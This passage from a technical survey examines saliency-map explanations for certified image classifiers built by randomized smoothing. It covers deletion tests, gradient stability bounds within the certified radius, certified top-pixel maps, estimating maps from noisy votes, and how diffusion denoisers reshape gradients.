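The standard network loses 65 points when the top-ranked pixels are removed and 55 when random pixels are removed, so its map accounts for only 10 points. The noise-trained network loses 30 and 5, so its map accounts for 25. Comparing only the losses from removing top-ranked pixels makes the standard network's map seem better at finding important pixels. If the test instead removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and rewarded a slow decline, the noise-trained network would have an advantage even with a random map.

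The choice of replacement for the removed pixels also matters, because no single replacement disrupts a noise-trained network and a standard one equally. Scattered grey pixels add fine detail, which noise-trained networks tolerate well. Large grey patches change the coarse structure, and Yin and colleagues found that noise-trained networks are more sensitive to such changes. Blurred patches remove fine detail that a noise-trained network hardly uses.

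Shah and colleagues ran into this problem when they skipped retraining. ResNets with standard training still did worse than those with adversarial training, but fully connected networks passed with either kind of training. Retraining avoids the unfamiliar images, but it means testing new networks instead of the original ones.

Srinivas and Fleuret kept differences in robustness from affecting the comparison by testing every map on the same network. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, including a standard one and one with a penalty on its logit gradients. Then they used the maps from all four to remove the least important pixels from the images given to the standard network. The gradient-penalised network's maps identified dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did.

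So a clearer map from one model can give information about another, at least for large changes such as replacing pixels with the average colour. The result doesn't show that the two networks use the same evidence. Any map that highlighted the object might do well, because a classifier can often recognise the object without the background. A map drawn by hand or by an edge detector would be a useful control. The borrowed map could also miss the fine patterns that make the standard network easy to attack.

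Srinivas and Fleuret measured accuracy in this test because using logits would bring back the shift problem. When a test changes an image from x to x′, the change in a shifted logit includes g(x′) − g(x), which has no effect on the prediction. A fair test of noise-trained networks would also measure accuracy, and would use a random ranking for each network as a baseline. BlockMNIST would be a good place to start, because blanking the square pattern would directly check whether each network can classify the image without it.

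## Whether the map is stable when the label is certified

Even a perfectly faithful map can be unstable, because the model's gradient may change sharply between two images that look the same. Retraining the network from a different random start, or drawing the map with a different σ or number of noisy copies, can also change the map. A method that gives stable maps under one of these changes may give unstable maps under another.

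A map's measured stability also depends on how the tester chooses the small changes to the image. Adding random noise shows how much the map typically varies, while an attack searches for the nearby image whose map differs most from the original.

The smoothing certificate does not rule out any of this instability, because it covers only the label, for one set of weights and one σ. Suppose two training runs produce one network that predicts the class when pixel 1 is bright enough and another that predicts it when pixel 2 is. If the class has a vote share of 0.90 at σ = 0.5 in both networks, both get a certified radius of 0.64, but one map highlights pixel 1 and the other highlights pixel 2.

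### How much the gradient can change inside the certified radius

The map of a single smoothed classifier can also change completely while the label is certified. Take a base network that outputs 1 if two noisy pixel values both lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise. At σ = 0.5, the image (0.7, 0.5) has a vote share of 0.894 and a certified radius of 0.63. The gradient of the vote share is (−0.17, 0), because the second pixel is in the middle of its interval, where a small change in either direction barely affects the vote share. The image (0.5, 0.7) is 0.28 away, inside the certified radius, so it must get the same label, but its gradient is (0, −0.17), which moves the map entirely from the first pixel to the second.

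There is a limit to how fast this can happen. The earlier formula for the smoothed gradient, E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², needs no derivative of f, so it is easy to differentiate again. Let s again be the noise along a direction u of length 1, in standard deviations. As the image moves along u, the slope of p in that direction changes at the rate

E[(s² − 1) f(x + ε)] / σ²

The s² comes from differentiating the noise density and the −1 from differentiating the factor ε. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the rate is largest when f is 1 on the copies with s² > 1 and 0 on all the others. The expectation is then

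∫ (s² − 1) φ(s) ds over |s| > 1 = 2φ(1) ≈ 0.484

where φ is the standard normal density. The opposite choice of f gives −0.484. The matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so these extremes also limit how fast the whole gradient can change, whichever way the image moves. Adding up the changes on the way from x to x + δ gives

‖∇p(x + δ) − ∇p(x)‖ ≤ 0.484 ‖δ‖ / σ²

At σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, the certified radius is 0.64 and the gradient is at most 0.35 long. Within that radius, the bound allows the gradient to change by up to 1.24. Reversing a gradient of length 0.35 takes a change of 0.70, so the bound does not exclude a completely different map under the same certified label. At the edge of the radius, the vote share could be close to one half, where the gradient can be up to 0.80 long. The two gradients can therefore differ by at most 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15, which is already less than 1.24,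 so the bound excludes nothing there.

The bound is more useful over short distances. A gradient can't turn by 90 degrees unless it changes by at least its own length. For a gradient of length 0.35, such a turn takes a perturbation of at least 0.18, and this minimum is proportional to the gradient's length.

More noise doesn't strengthen the guarantee for the map at the edge of the certified radius. The bound on the gradient's change there is 0.484Φ⁻¹(pA)/σ, and the gradient's length is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(pA))/σ. Both are proportional to 1/σ, so the ratio of the first to the second depends only on the vote share pA. It is 3.5 at a vote share of 0.90 and 42 at 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the images whose labels are most secure, because their gradients are so short that a tiny change can rearrange the map.

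These figures are worst cases, and a trained network may behave much better. Neither this bound nor the one on the gradient's length applies to averaged logits.

### New training data and new networks

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia ask how much a map depends on the particular images used in training. They compare each map with the average map over all possible training sets, and define the stability error by how much the distance between the two can change when one of the n training images changes. For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, they prove an upper bound on this error for the plain gradient. For SmoothGrad, they multiply the same bound by

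(A/σ)^(1/(1 + βc))

Here A depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β on the smoothness of the training loss, and c on the learning rate. The bound shrinks as σ grows, but more slowly than the 1/σ rate mentioned in the paper's introduction. With βc = 1, for example, halving the bound requires quadrupling σ. When σ is smaller than A, the factor exceeds 1, so the guarantee for SmoothGrad is weaker than the one for the plain gradient.

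More smoothing also moves the map away from the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia call the expected distance between them the fidelity error and prove that it is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of pixel values and Λ depends on the weights. This error matters when the map is meant to explain the original network, but not when it explains a classifier smoothed at the same σ.

One experiment split each training set into two halves and trained a separate network on each half, using ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each ImageNet half had 500,000 images. As σ increased, the two networks' maps moved closer together and further from the unsmoothed maps. The distance between two maps also falls if smoothing simply shrinks all their values, so comparing their structure and the ranking of their values is more informative.

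The table gives two such comparisons on ImageNet, before and after smoothing over 100 copies with noise at 15% of the pixel range. SSIM measures structural similarity. The overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500, divided by the number in either. Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

| Networks compared | Map | SSIM, before and after | Overlap, before and after |
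|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, separate training halves | Plain gradient | 0.163, 0.227 | 0.061, 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, separate training halves | Integrated Gradients | 0.270, 0.326 | 0.085, 0.163 |
| ResNet-50, separate training halves | Grad-CAM | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.110, 0.158 |
| ResNet-50, two training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.150, 0.179 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095, 0.140 | 0.025, 0.068 |
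| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201, 0.201 | 0.047, 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268, 0.242 | 0.053, 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap in every row, though SSIM fell in two of them. The maps were still far from stable. An overlap of 0.122 means the two maps shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 before smoothing and 5 for two random selections on a 224 × 224 image. Nearly four fifths of the top pixels still depended on which half of the data the network was trained on.

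Whether this instability matters depends on what the map is for. A doctor looking for signs of disease in eye scans would want a pattern that any well-trained network finds. An engineer debugging one network needs to see its peculiarities, even if retraining would remove them.

Greater similarity may also be misleading. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared the SmoothGrad maps of a standard ResNet-50 with the plain gradients of an adversarially trained one. As they increased the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the similarity between the two networks' maps rose to about 1.4 times its original value, although the networks themselves hadn't changed. Some of the agreement in the table could likewise come from smoothing away what is specific to each network and leaving an outline that most networks share. Knowing how σ affects tests that randomise a network's weights would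 help to show how much of the agreement arises this way, but Ye and Farnia leave that question open.

### Changing SmoothGrad's settings

Bansal and colleagues also tested how much SmoothGrad maps depend on σ. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. For each of 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly, they compared the map at σ = 0.2 with the maps at 0.1 and 0.3.

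The adversarially trained networks gave steadier maps. For GoogLeNet, adversarial training raised the average rank correlation between maps by a factor of 2.5. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the standard network's average was at most 0.4, which means a modest change in σ rearranged most of its ranking.

Bansal and colleagues argue that σ is an arbitrary choice and ideally should not affect the map. That is a fair objection when the map is meant to explain a standard network, but for a smoothed classifier the choice is not arbitrary, because the map can use the same σ as the vote.

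Maps made from fewer noisy copies vary more because of sampling error. At σ = 0.15, maps from 50 copies closely matched those from 100 to 800 copies for the adversarially trained networks, but less closely for the standard ones. For the standard ResNet-50, the total pixel difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was more than five times as large as for the adversarially trained version. A standard network may therefore need more copies than an adversarially trained one.

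These comparisons don't include networks trained on Gaussian noise, which may show a similar effect of a different size.

### Small image changes after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes plain-gradient maps much steadier under random noise. When Bansal and colleagues added noise of level 0.1 to each image, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for standard ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation for standard networks must have been below 0.03, which means their maps before and after were almost unrelated.

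The benefit may not extend to deliberate attacks. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small MNIST networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, without changing the label. Of the pixels in the top quarter of the map, 57.3% stayed there for the standard network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one. The overlap expected by chance is 25%. Adversarial training made the maps look better before the attack but hardly protected them from it.

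Training against attacks on the map itself worked far better. Levine and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the gradients at the clean and attacked images. This raised the overlap above 80% with little loss of accuracy, but it gave no guarantee.

Steadiness also looks different when the measure takes the model's output into account. Bhusal and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones and tested a way of making the latter's maps steadier. Their starting point is a one-layer model H(w·x), for which the plain gradient changes by at most

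sup|H″| ‖w‖² ‖δ‖

The limit on the curvature comes from the activation function and the weights here, whereas in the smoothed classifier it comes from the noise.

Under random noise, the adversarially trained networks' maps again changed less than the standard ones' did, as measured by SSIM. The second measure, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in a map M with the change in the logits z:

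ROS = max over x′ of ‖(M(x) − M(x′)) / M(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

The division inside the norm in the numerator is pixel by pixel, x′ ranges over nearby images with the same label, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, because a high value means the map changed a lot while the model's output hardly changed.

To reduce ROS, Bhusal and colleagues inserted a block after the first convolutional or residual block of the adversarially trained network. The new block blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original features. This differs from Gaussian-noise training because the filter averages neighbouring positions and adds no random noise to the image or the features.

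| ROS (lower is better) | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, blurred features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

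Adversarial training made ROS worse in every row, and blurring recovered between about 5% and 80% of that loss. The blurred networks kept almost all the sparsity from adversarial training (the Gini index changed by at most 0.01), and their maps were steadier under random noise. But accuracy on ImageNette fell from 70.8% to 66.6%.

Outside Fashion-MNIST, the differences are small and reported without error bars. One of them is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with blurred features. A Gaussian filter is also not clearly the best choice. A mean filter lowered the plain-gradient ROS on ImageNette to 2.52, better than the standard network, but raised the Integrated Gradients value on Fashion-MNIST to 10.18.

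The apparent trade-off may come partly from the measures. Adversarial training makes logits less sensitive to the image, which shrinks the denominator of ROS. If it halved the relative change in a map and cut the change in the logits to a quarter, ROS would double even though the map had become steadier. Sparse maps also score worse on ROS because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value. A change of 0.01 counts as 1% on a pixel with value 1 and as 1,000% on one with value 0.001. SSIM has the opposite bias because it counts two almost black patches as nearly identical. Sparsity alone could therefore improve SSIM and worsen ROS.

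Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. For 20 images, each student rated maps from all three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced which map.

| Average rating | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, blurred features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
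| Makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students chose the map from the network with blurred features as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from ordinary adversarial training and 15% chose the standard network's. Blurring evidently made the maps more convincing, although it raised trust by only 0.06 points. But the students never saw how a map changed when its image changed, so their ratings don't measure stability. They also couldn't check whether a map was correct.

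### Certifying the top-ranked pixels

Randomised smoothing can certify a map as well as a label. Levine and colleagues take any map whose values lie between 0 and 1 and average it over noisy copies of the image. The bound on how much a vote share can change then also applies to each pixel's average, h. When the image moves a distance ρ, Φ⁻¹(h) can change by at most ρ/σ.

For two pixels to swap places, the higher one must fall or the lower one must rise. Pixel i is therefore certain to stay above pixel j if

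Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h_j

For example, with σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with an average of 0.80 stays above every pixel with an average of 0.70 or less.

These pairwise guarantees also give a minimum for how many of the top K pixels remain in the top K. Suppose K is 100 and the 60th-ranked pixel is certain to stay above the 140th. Then at least 60 of the top 100 remain. If a pixel originally ranked below 140th enters the new top 100, every pixel in the original top 60 still ranks above it, so all 60 remain. If none does, the only possible newcomers are the 40 pixels ranked 101st to 140th, so at least 60 of the original 100 remain.

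In practice, each average is estimated from a finite number of copies, and the certificate has to allow for the error in each estimate. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies and 150,528 pixel values, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.395 in each direction. Two pixels' averages would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the certificate useless. With 8,192 copies, the allowance drops to 0.031.

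Levine and colleagues got almost no guarantee for ordinary gradient maps on ImageNet when they scaled each map of absolute gradients to a maximum of 1 and averaged the results. This is probably because a few extreme pixels push most of the others close to zero, where the gaps between values are too small to support a guarantee. Averaging squared gradients was worse, with the best certificate covering 0.023% of the top-ranked values.

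The version that worked sets the top-ranked fraction τ of values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top fraction τ. This spreads the averages out and gives useful certificates. If τ is half the fraction of values that K represents, a pixel value that ranks in the top K/2 in at least half of the copies is certain to stay in the top K, provided the perturbation is small compared with σ and there are enough copies.

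The guarantee covers only short distances. The ImageNet tests used ρ = 0.03, about a twentieth of the 0.64 label radius in the earlier example. The guarantee gives a minimum overlap for the whole map but doesn't identify which pixels are safe. Because the method discards the signs and sizes of the gradients before averaging, the certified map is not the gradient of the smoothed classifier.

### Certifying individual pixels

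Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their method treats a map as a set of yes-or-no decisions and holds a vote on every pixel:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute a map, using any explanation method.
2. Label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies, with σ = 0.15.
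4. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same label with a probability above 0.75. Otherwise abstain on that pixel.

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. For every image within that distance, most noisy copies still give each certified pixel the same label. With 99.9% confidence, this holds for all the certified pixels at once. Inside the radius, however, the share of noisy copies that give a pixel its label can fall from 75% to just over 50%, in which case the procedure would abstain. The theorem as printed therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it says that the procedure would return the same result at the new image.

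Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When they computed maps at the level of input pixels, most gradient-based maps were too unstable to certify, even at a radius of 0.10. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and records how the score changes, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network according to fixed rules.

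Plain gradients and Guided Backprop had some of the highest shares of certified pixels at the last spatial layer of the convolutional networks. Anani and colleagues checked what those pixels showed by placing four images from different classes in a grid and measuring how many of the pixels certified as important fell on the image of the class being explained. For these two methods, the result was close to random. Their maps had almost the same grid-like pattern whatever the image showed, so they were very stable but gave almost no information about the image.

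The share of certified pixels can mislead in another way, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. When K is small, most of the certified area may be background. Anani and colleagues therefore also draw maps that show important, unimportant and undecided pixels in different colours.

The threshold and the number of copies also limit what can be certified. When the threshold was raised to 0.95 without adding copies, no method had any certified pixels. This was unavoidable because, at 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies shows only that the probability is at least about 0.93, and correcting for testing thousands of pixels at once lowers that bound further.

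More noise would extend the radius. At σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, it would be 0.34, still about half the label radius for a vote share of 0.90. But Anani and colleagues found that most methods had fewer certified pixels at larger radii, and the largest radius they tested was 0.22. They didn't test noise-trained networks, whose gradients may change less under the added noise. The certificate also applies only to one set of weights, one explanation method and one choice of K, so a pixel certified as important could lose that status after retraining.

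## How to read an explanation of a certified model

Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a photograph "gazelle". At σ = 0.5, the base classifier gives that label to 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, which yields a certified radius of 0.63. The software displays a map with bright pixels on the animal's horns. Whether this map explains the certified label depends on five choices that the map does not show.

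| Choice | What matches the certified label | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The smoothed classifier, including any denoiser | The map describes an uncertified network |
| Score | The vote share of the winning class | Averaged probabilities follow a related score, and averaged logits may favour another class |
| Noise level | The σ used for the vote | The map explains a classifier smoothed at another level |
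| Number of copies | Enough for two independent maps to agree | Part of the pattern comes from the noise drawn |
| Display | Signed values, with the gradient's length beside the map | An almost flat gradient looks as bright as a steep one |

The certified radius provides a useful scale for the display. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, the gradient of the radius is

∇R = σ∇p / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

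∇R is the gradient of the vote share multiplied by one number (2.85 in the gazelle example), so both give the same map after rescaling. The earlier limit on ∇p implies that ∇R is never longer than 1. A length of 0.7 means that a small step in the worst direction shrinks the radius by 0.7 times the length of the step. Unlike the brightness of rescaled maps, these lengths can be compared between images with different vote shares. If the certificate also uses the runner-up's vote share, ∇R depends on both classes, and the map may highlight whatever distinguishes a gazelle from an impala.

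The noise level isn't always one number for the whole model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) goes beyond a single global σ. If σ depends on the image, the full gradient of the vote share is

∇p + (∂p/∂σ) ∇σ(x)

where ∇p holds σ fixed. The extra term is zero wherever small changes to the image leave σ unchanged. Elsewhere, a map made at a fixed σ leaves out part of the model's response.

### The plain gradient of the base network

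Most explanation tools take one network and one image, so the easiest map to make is the base network's plain gradient at the clean image. This map can mislead a reader about how easily the label could change. Suppose the base network's logit for "gazelle" is 2 higher than the next highest, and the gradient of that difference has length 10. By a straight-line estimate, a perturbation of length 0.2 could flip the label, yet the certificate rules out any flip within 0.63. The two are consistent because the gradient describes one run of the base network and the certificate describes the vote.

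If the base network is very confident about the clean image, its probability gradient is close to zero, but the gradient of the vote share could still have a length of up to 0.35. A reader who sees only the base network's gradient might therefore make the opposite mistake and conclude that no pixel matters much.

Much of the grain in a map may cancel out in the vote, so a grainy map does not necessarily mean that the certified label depends on scattered pixels. The base network also trained almost entirely on images far noisier than the clean photograph, so it may give the photograph a different label. In that case, the "gazelle" map explains the score of a class that the network did not predict. Running the network once on the clean photograph would show whether the labels differ.

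The plain gradient is safe to use in the special case of a two-class linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing such a classifier leaves its decisions unchanged and that the certificate then gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The logit gradient is perpendicular to that boundary, so it is correct for both the original and the smoothed model. This is not guaranteed for deep networks.

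### Estimating a map from the votes

To explain the vote itself, we can use the earlier formula that needs no derivative of the base network. Let v_j be 1 if noisy copy j votes for "gazelle" and 0 otherwise, and let ε_j be the noise added to that copy. With N copies, the estimate is

∇p ≈ (1/(Nσ²)) Σ_j ε_j v_j

If a pixel hardly affects the vote, its entry has a standard error of about √(p/N)/σ. With p = 0.90, σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, this is 0.006. Subtracting p from each v_j reduces the standard error to √(p(1 − p)/N)/σ, or 0.0019. This doesn't change the expected result, because the noise averages to zero.

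The gradient's length is at most 0.35, so the root-mean-square size of its 150,528 entries is at most 0.35/√150,528, or about 0.0009. Even with the better estimator and the steepest possible gradient, the typical error is twice the typical value, and the cosine similarity between the estimated and true maps would be about 0.43.

The next table gives the number of copies needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the largest possible root-mean-square value. The times assume that 100,000 copies take 110 seconds, as they did for Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

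| Vote share | Copies | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 0.90 | 44 million | 13 hours |
| 0.99 | 210 million | 64 hours |

Changing σ doesn't help, because the error and the largest possible gradient are both proportional to 1/σ. Real gradients are probably shorter than this maximum, so estimating them would take even more copies.

A very sparse map is easier to recover. If 1,000 pixel values held the entire gradient, each could have a size of about 0.011, nearly six times the standard error. A display that highlighted every value above three standard errors would also highlight about 400 of the other values by chance, but a threshold of five standard errors would remove almost all of these false bright dots.

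Coarser maps also take much less computation. One can divide the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and estimate how the vote share changes when a whole patch gets brighter. For a change of length 1, the standard error is still 0.0019, but there are now only 196 values to estimate. If the gradient is constant within each patch, their root-mean-square size can reach 0.025, or 13 standard errors. The certification run already produces the necessary votes and noise, so the software only has to keep running sums. However, opposite effects within a patch cancel, so a patch with strong fine detail could appear irrelevant.

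Vote-based maps are harder to obtain when certification uses fewer samples. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, report that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little reduction in the radius. A map requires more samples than a certificate because it needs a value for every pixel rather than a single vote share. With 1,000 copies, the standard error in the gazelle example rises to 0.019, about 21 times the largest possible root-mean-square value, and even the 14 × 14 map would be mostly noise.

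Seferis and colleagues also extend smoothing to models that answer questions about images. They add noise to the image, keep the text prompt fixed, and use a second model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. If the second model makes mistakes at a rate e that doesn't depend on the image, the counted vote share is

q = e + (1 − 2e)p

The gradient is (1 − 2e)∇p, so the mistakes shrink the map without changing its pattern. If mistakes are more common on some images than on others, the map will partly reflect the second model.

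### Using averaged probabilities instead

When the network's gradients are available, averaging the gradients of its softmax probability over the noisy copies is usually more practical, because each copy then provides a derivative for every pixel instead of a single vote. The number of copies needed depends on how much the gradients vary, which is easy to check by comparing maps made from separate halves of the copies.

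The averaged probability can change without changing the vote. If brightening the horns raises the probability of "gazelle" from 0.6 to 0.8 on every copy, the average rises by 0.2 but no vote changes. Dividing the logits by a number below 1 before the softmax brings the averaged probability closer to the vote share, but it also concentrates the gradient on the few copies near a boundary, so the average needs more copies.

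Another option is to certify the averaged probability, since the earlier bound also applies to it. The map and the certificate can then use the same score, though the radius may be smaller. Suppose the base network gives "gazelle" a probability of 0.8 on the 90% of copies that vote for it and 0.1 on the rest. The average is 0.73, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.31, before allowing for sampling error.

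If the certificate has to cover the vote, the votes can still show how good the substitute is. Scale the averaged-probability map to length 1 and call it u. The slope of the vote share in the direction u is

(1/(Nσ²)) Σ_j (u·ε_j)(v_j − p)

This is a single number, so it can be estimated from 100,000 votes with a standard error of 0.0019, as long as u comes from different noisy copies. The length of the vote share's gradient is also easier to estimate than its individual entries. The dot product of two vote-based maps, made from 50,000 copies each, is an unbiased estimate of the squared length because the errors in the two maps are independent. Its standard error is about 0.003.

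Dividing the slope by the length gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the slope is 0.15 and the squared length is 0.04, the length is 0.20 and the cosine is 0.75. The substitute would then point in roughly the right direction but miss a substantial part of what affects the vote. This check works even when the vote's own map would be too noisy to draw, but it fails if the vote's gradient is so short that the estimate of its squared length is mostly error.

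### Denoisers in front of ordinary classifiers

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to certify an existing classifier without retraining it. The method puts a denoiser in front of the classifier and smooths the combination. On ImageNet, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together, and the original classifier is no more robust when it runs alone.

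Some of their denoisers learned to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible. Others learned to produce images that the classifier would label the same way as the clean one. The second kind gave better certificates but left strange artefacts, for example in a picture of an elephant at σ = 1.0. It is not a neutral image filter, because it can learn which features the classifier uses. In some tests it was trained with a different classifier from the one it later protected, so structure in the map could even come from that third network.

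Salman and colleagues also certified commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to their networks, using 100 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25. At a vote share of 0.90, a map estimated from those votes would have a standard error of 0.12 per pixel value, while the map's true root-mean-square value can be at most 0.0018. The label from such a service can therefore be certified even though users have no practical way to explain it pixel by pixel.

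Later systems use diffusion models as denoisers. Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser once per noisy copy because classifiers were more accurate on the results than on images denoised in many small steps. They suggest that with repeated denoising, the denoiser does part of the classification because it fills in details that the noise has hidden. If noise hides an animal's head, for example, the denoiser may add horns, and the classifier then only has to recognise what was added. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses many denoising steps, with guidance that adapts to the image. In such a system, the denoiser may largely determine the choice between two classes before the image reaches the classifier.

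Diffusion models also change the units of a gradient map, because they usually take pixels scaled from −1 to 1. Carlini and colleagues halve the certified radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and the same conversion doubles the gradients. Doubling doesn't change the look of a map that is rescaled for display, but it does change the gradient's reported length.

### How a denoiser filters the gradient

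Let D(t) be the denoised version of a noisy image t, and h the classifier's score. By the chain rule,

∇h(D(t)), taken with respect to t, = J(t)ᵀ g

where g is the classifier's gradient at the denoised image and J(t) is the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. The denoiser therefore transforms the classifier's gradient before it reaches the map.

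For an ideal denoiser, we can work out J(t) exactly. Its output is the average clean image given t:

D(t) = ∫ x p(x) q(t − x) dx / ∫ p(x) q(t − x) dx

Here p(x) is the density of clean images and q is again that of the noise. With the same derivative of q as in Tweedie's formula, the quotient rule gives

J(t) = (E[xxᵀ | t] − E[x | t]E[x | t]ᵀ)/σ² = Cov(x | t)/σ²

*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) proves this result and extends it to higher moments. The covariance describes how the clean image could still vary once the noisy one is known. In the paper's tests on faces, moving along the covariance's main directions changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open.

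The denoiser strengthens or preserves the parts of the gradient along such directions and weakens the rest. Suppose clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v along some direction. The ideal denoiser then multiplies the gradient in that direction by v/(v + σ²). At σ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8 for a coarse pattern with v = 1 and 0.01 for fine grain with v = 0.0025. If the classifier's own gradient is 1 for the coarse pattern and 10 for the grain, the combined system's gradient is 0.8 for the pattern and 0.1 for the grain. Adding the denoiser therefore changes the grain's gradient from ten times larger than the pattern's to eight times smaller, although the classifier hasn't changed.

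The filtered map correctly describes the certified system, which responds weakly to the grain. But a map may look recognisable because of what the denoiser learned about images, so it doesn't show that the classifier has learned what a gazelle looks like.

Trained denoisers only approximate this ideal. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) found that a trained denoiser's Jacobian was far from symmetric and had a negative eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue can reverse part of the classifier's gradient. The asymmetry also matters because a map uses the transpose of J(t). The changes in a denoiser's output may look like real image changes even when the input directions that cause them look less natural.

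Different denoisers can also filter the same classifier differently, so two that restore images equally well could produce noticeably different maps. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compared three image generators trained on ImageNet. The better generators' Jacobians had larger leading eigenvalues, especially at high and medium noise levels, although the generators' denoising errors were practically the same. These models work on compressed representations of images, so the result may not carry over exactly to denoisers used for certification.

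### A control for the denoiser's effect

A simple experiment could show how much of a map's appearance comes from the denoiser:

1. Make the usual map for the certified system, averaged over noisy copies.
2. Replace the classifier's score with r·x, where r is a fixed image of random noise, and make the map again with the same denoiser and the same noisy copies.
3. Repeat this with several choices of r, with an untrained classifier, and with one trained on shuffled labels.
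4. Show people the maps without the photograph and ask them to name the object.

The score r·x contains no information about any class. If people still recognise the gazelle in its maps, the denoiser and the photograph are enough to make a map recognisable. Anything the real classifier's map shows beyond what the random ones show, such as consistent signs or a focus on the horns, would be better evidence of what the classifier contributes. The random vector r has to stay the same for every copy, because fresh random vectors would mostly cancel in the average and make the control look worse than it should.

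Comparing the certified system with one that needs no denoiser would also help. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to noisy images by training a few added parameters. The adapted transformer reached over 61% certified accuracy on ImageNet, comparable to a system with a diffusion denoiser. If its maps looked just as much like objects, the denoiser couldn't be necessary for that appearance. But the adaptation changes what the classifier responds to, so this comparison can't replace the random control.

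The closest published test seems to come from research on counterfactual explanations, which change an image slightly but realistically so that the classifier gives it another label. Ordinary adversarial attacks also change the label, but their changes usually look like noise. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) put a diffusion model in front of the classifier without changing the classifier's weights. The diffusion model added some noise to the image and then removed it, and the attack followed gradients through the whole process. On photographs of faces, the attack now changed visible features such as a smile, and the label changed in at least 95% of cases.

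Since the classifier was the same, the diffusion model must have made the difference. The high success rate shows that the classifier still influenced the result, but it doesn't separate what the classifier learned about smiles from what the diffusion model learned. Jeanneret and colleagues used the diffusion model again to blend the changed region into the photograph, so their final images depend on it even more than a gradient map would.

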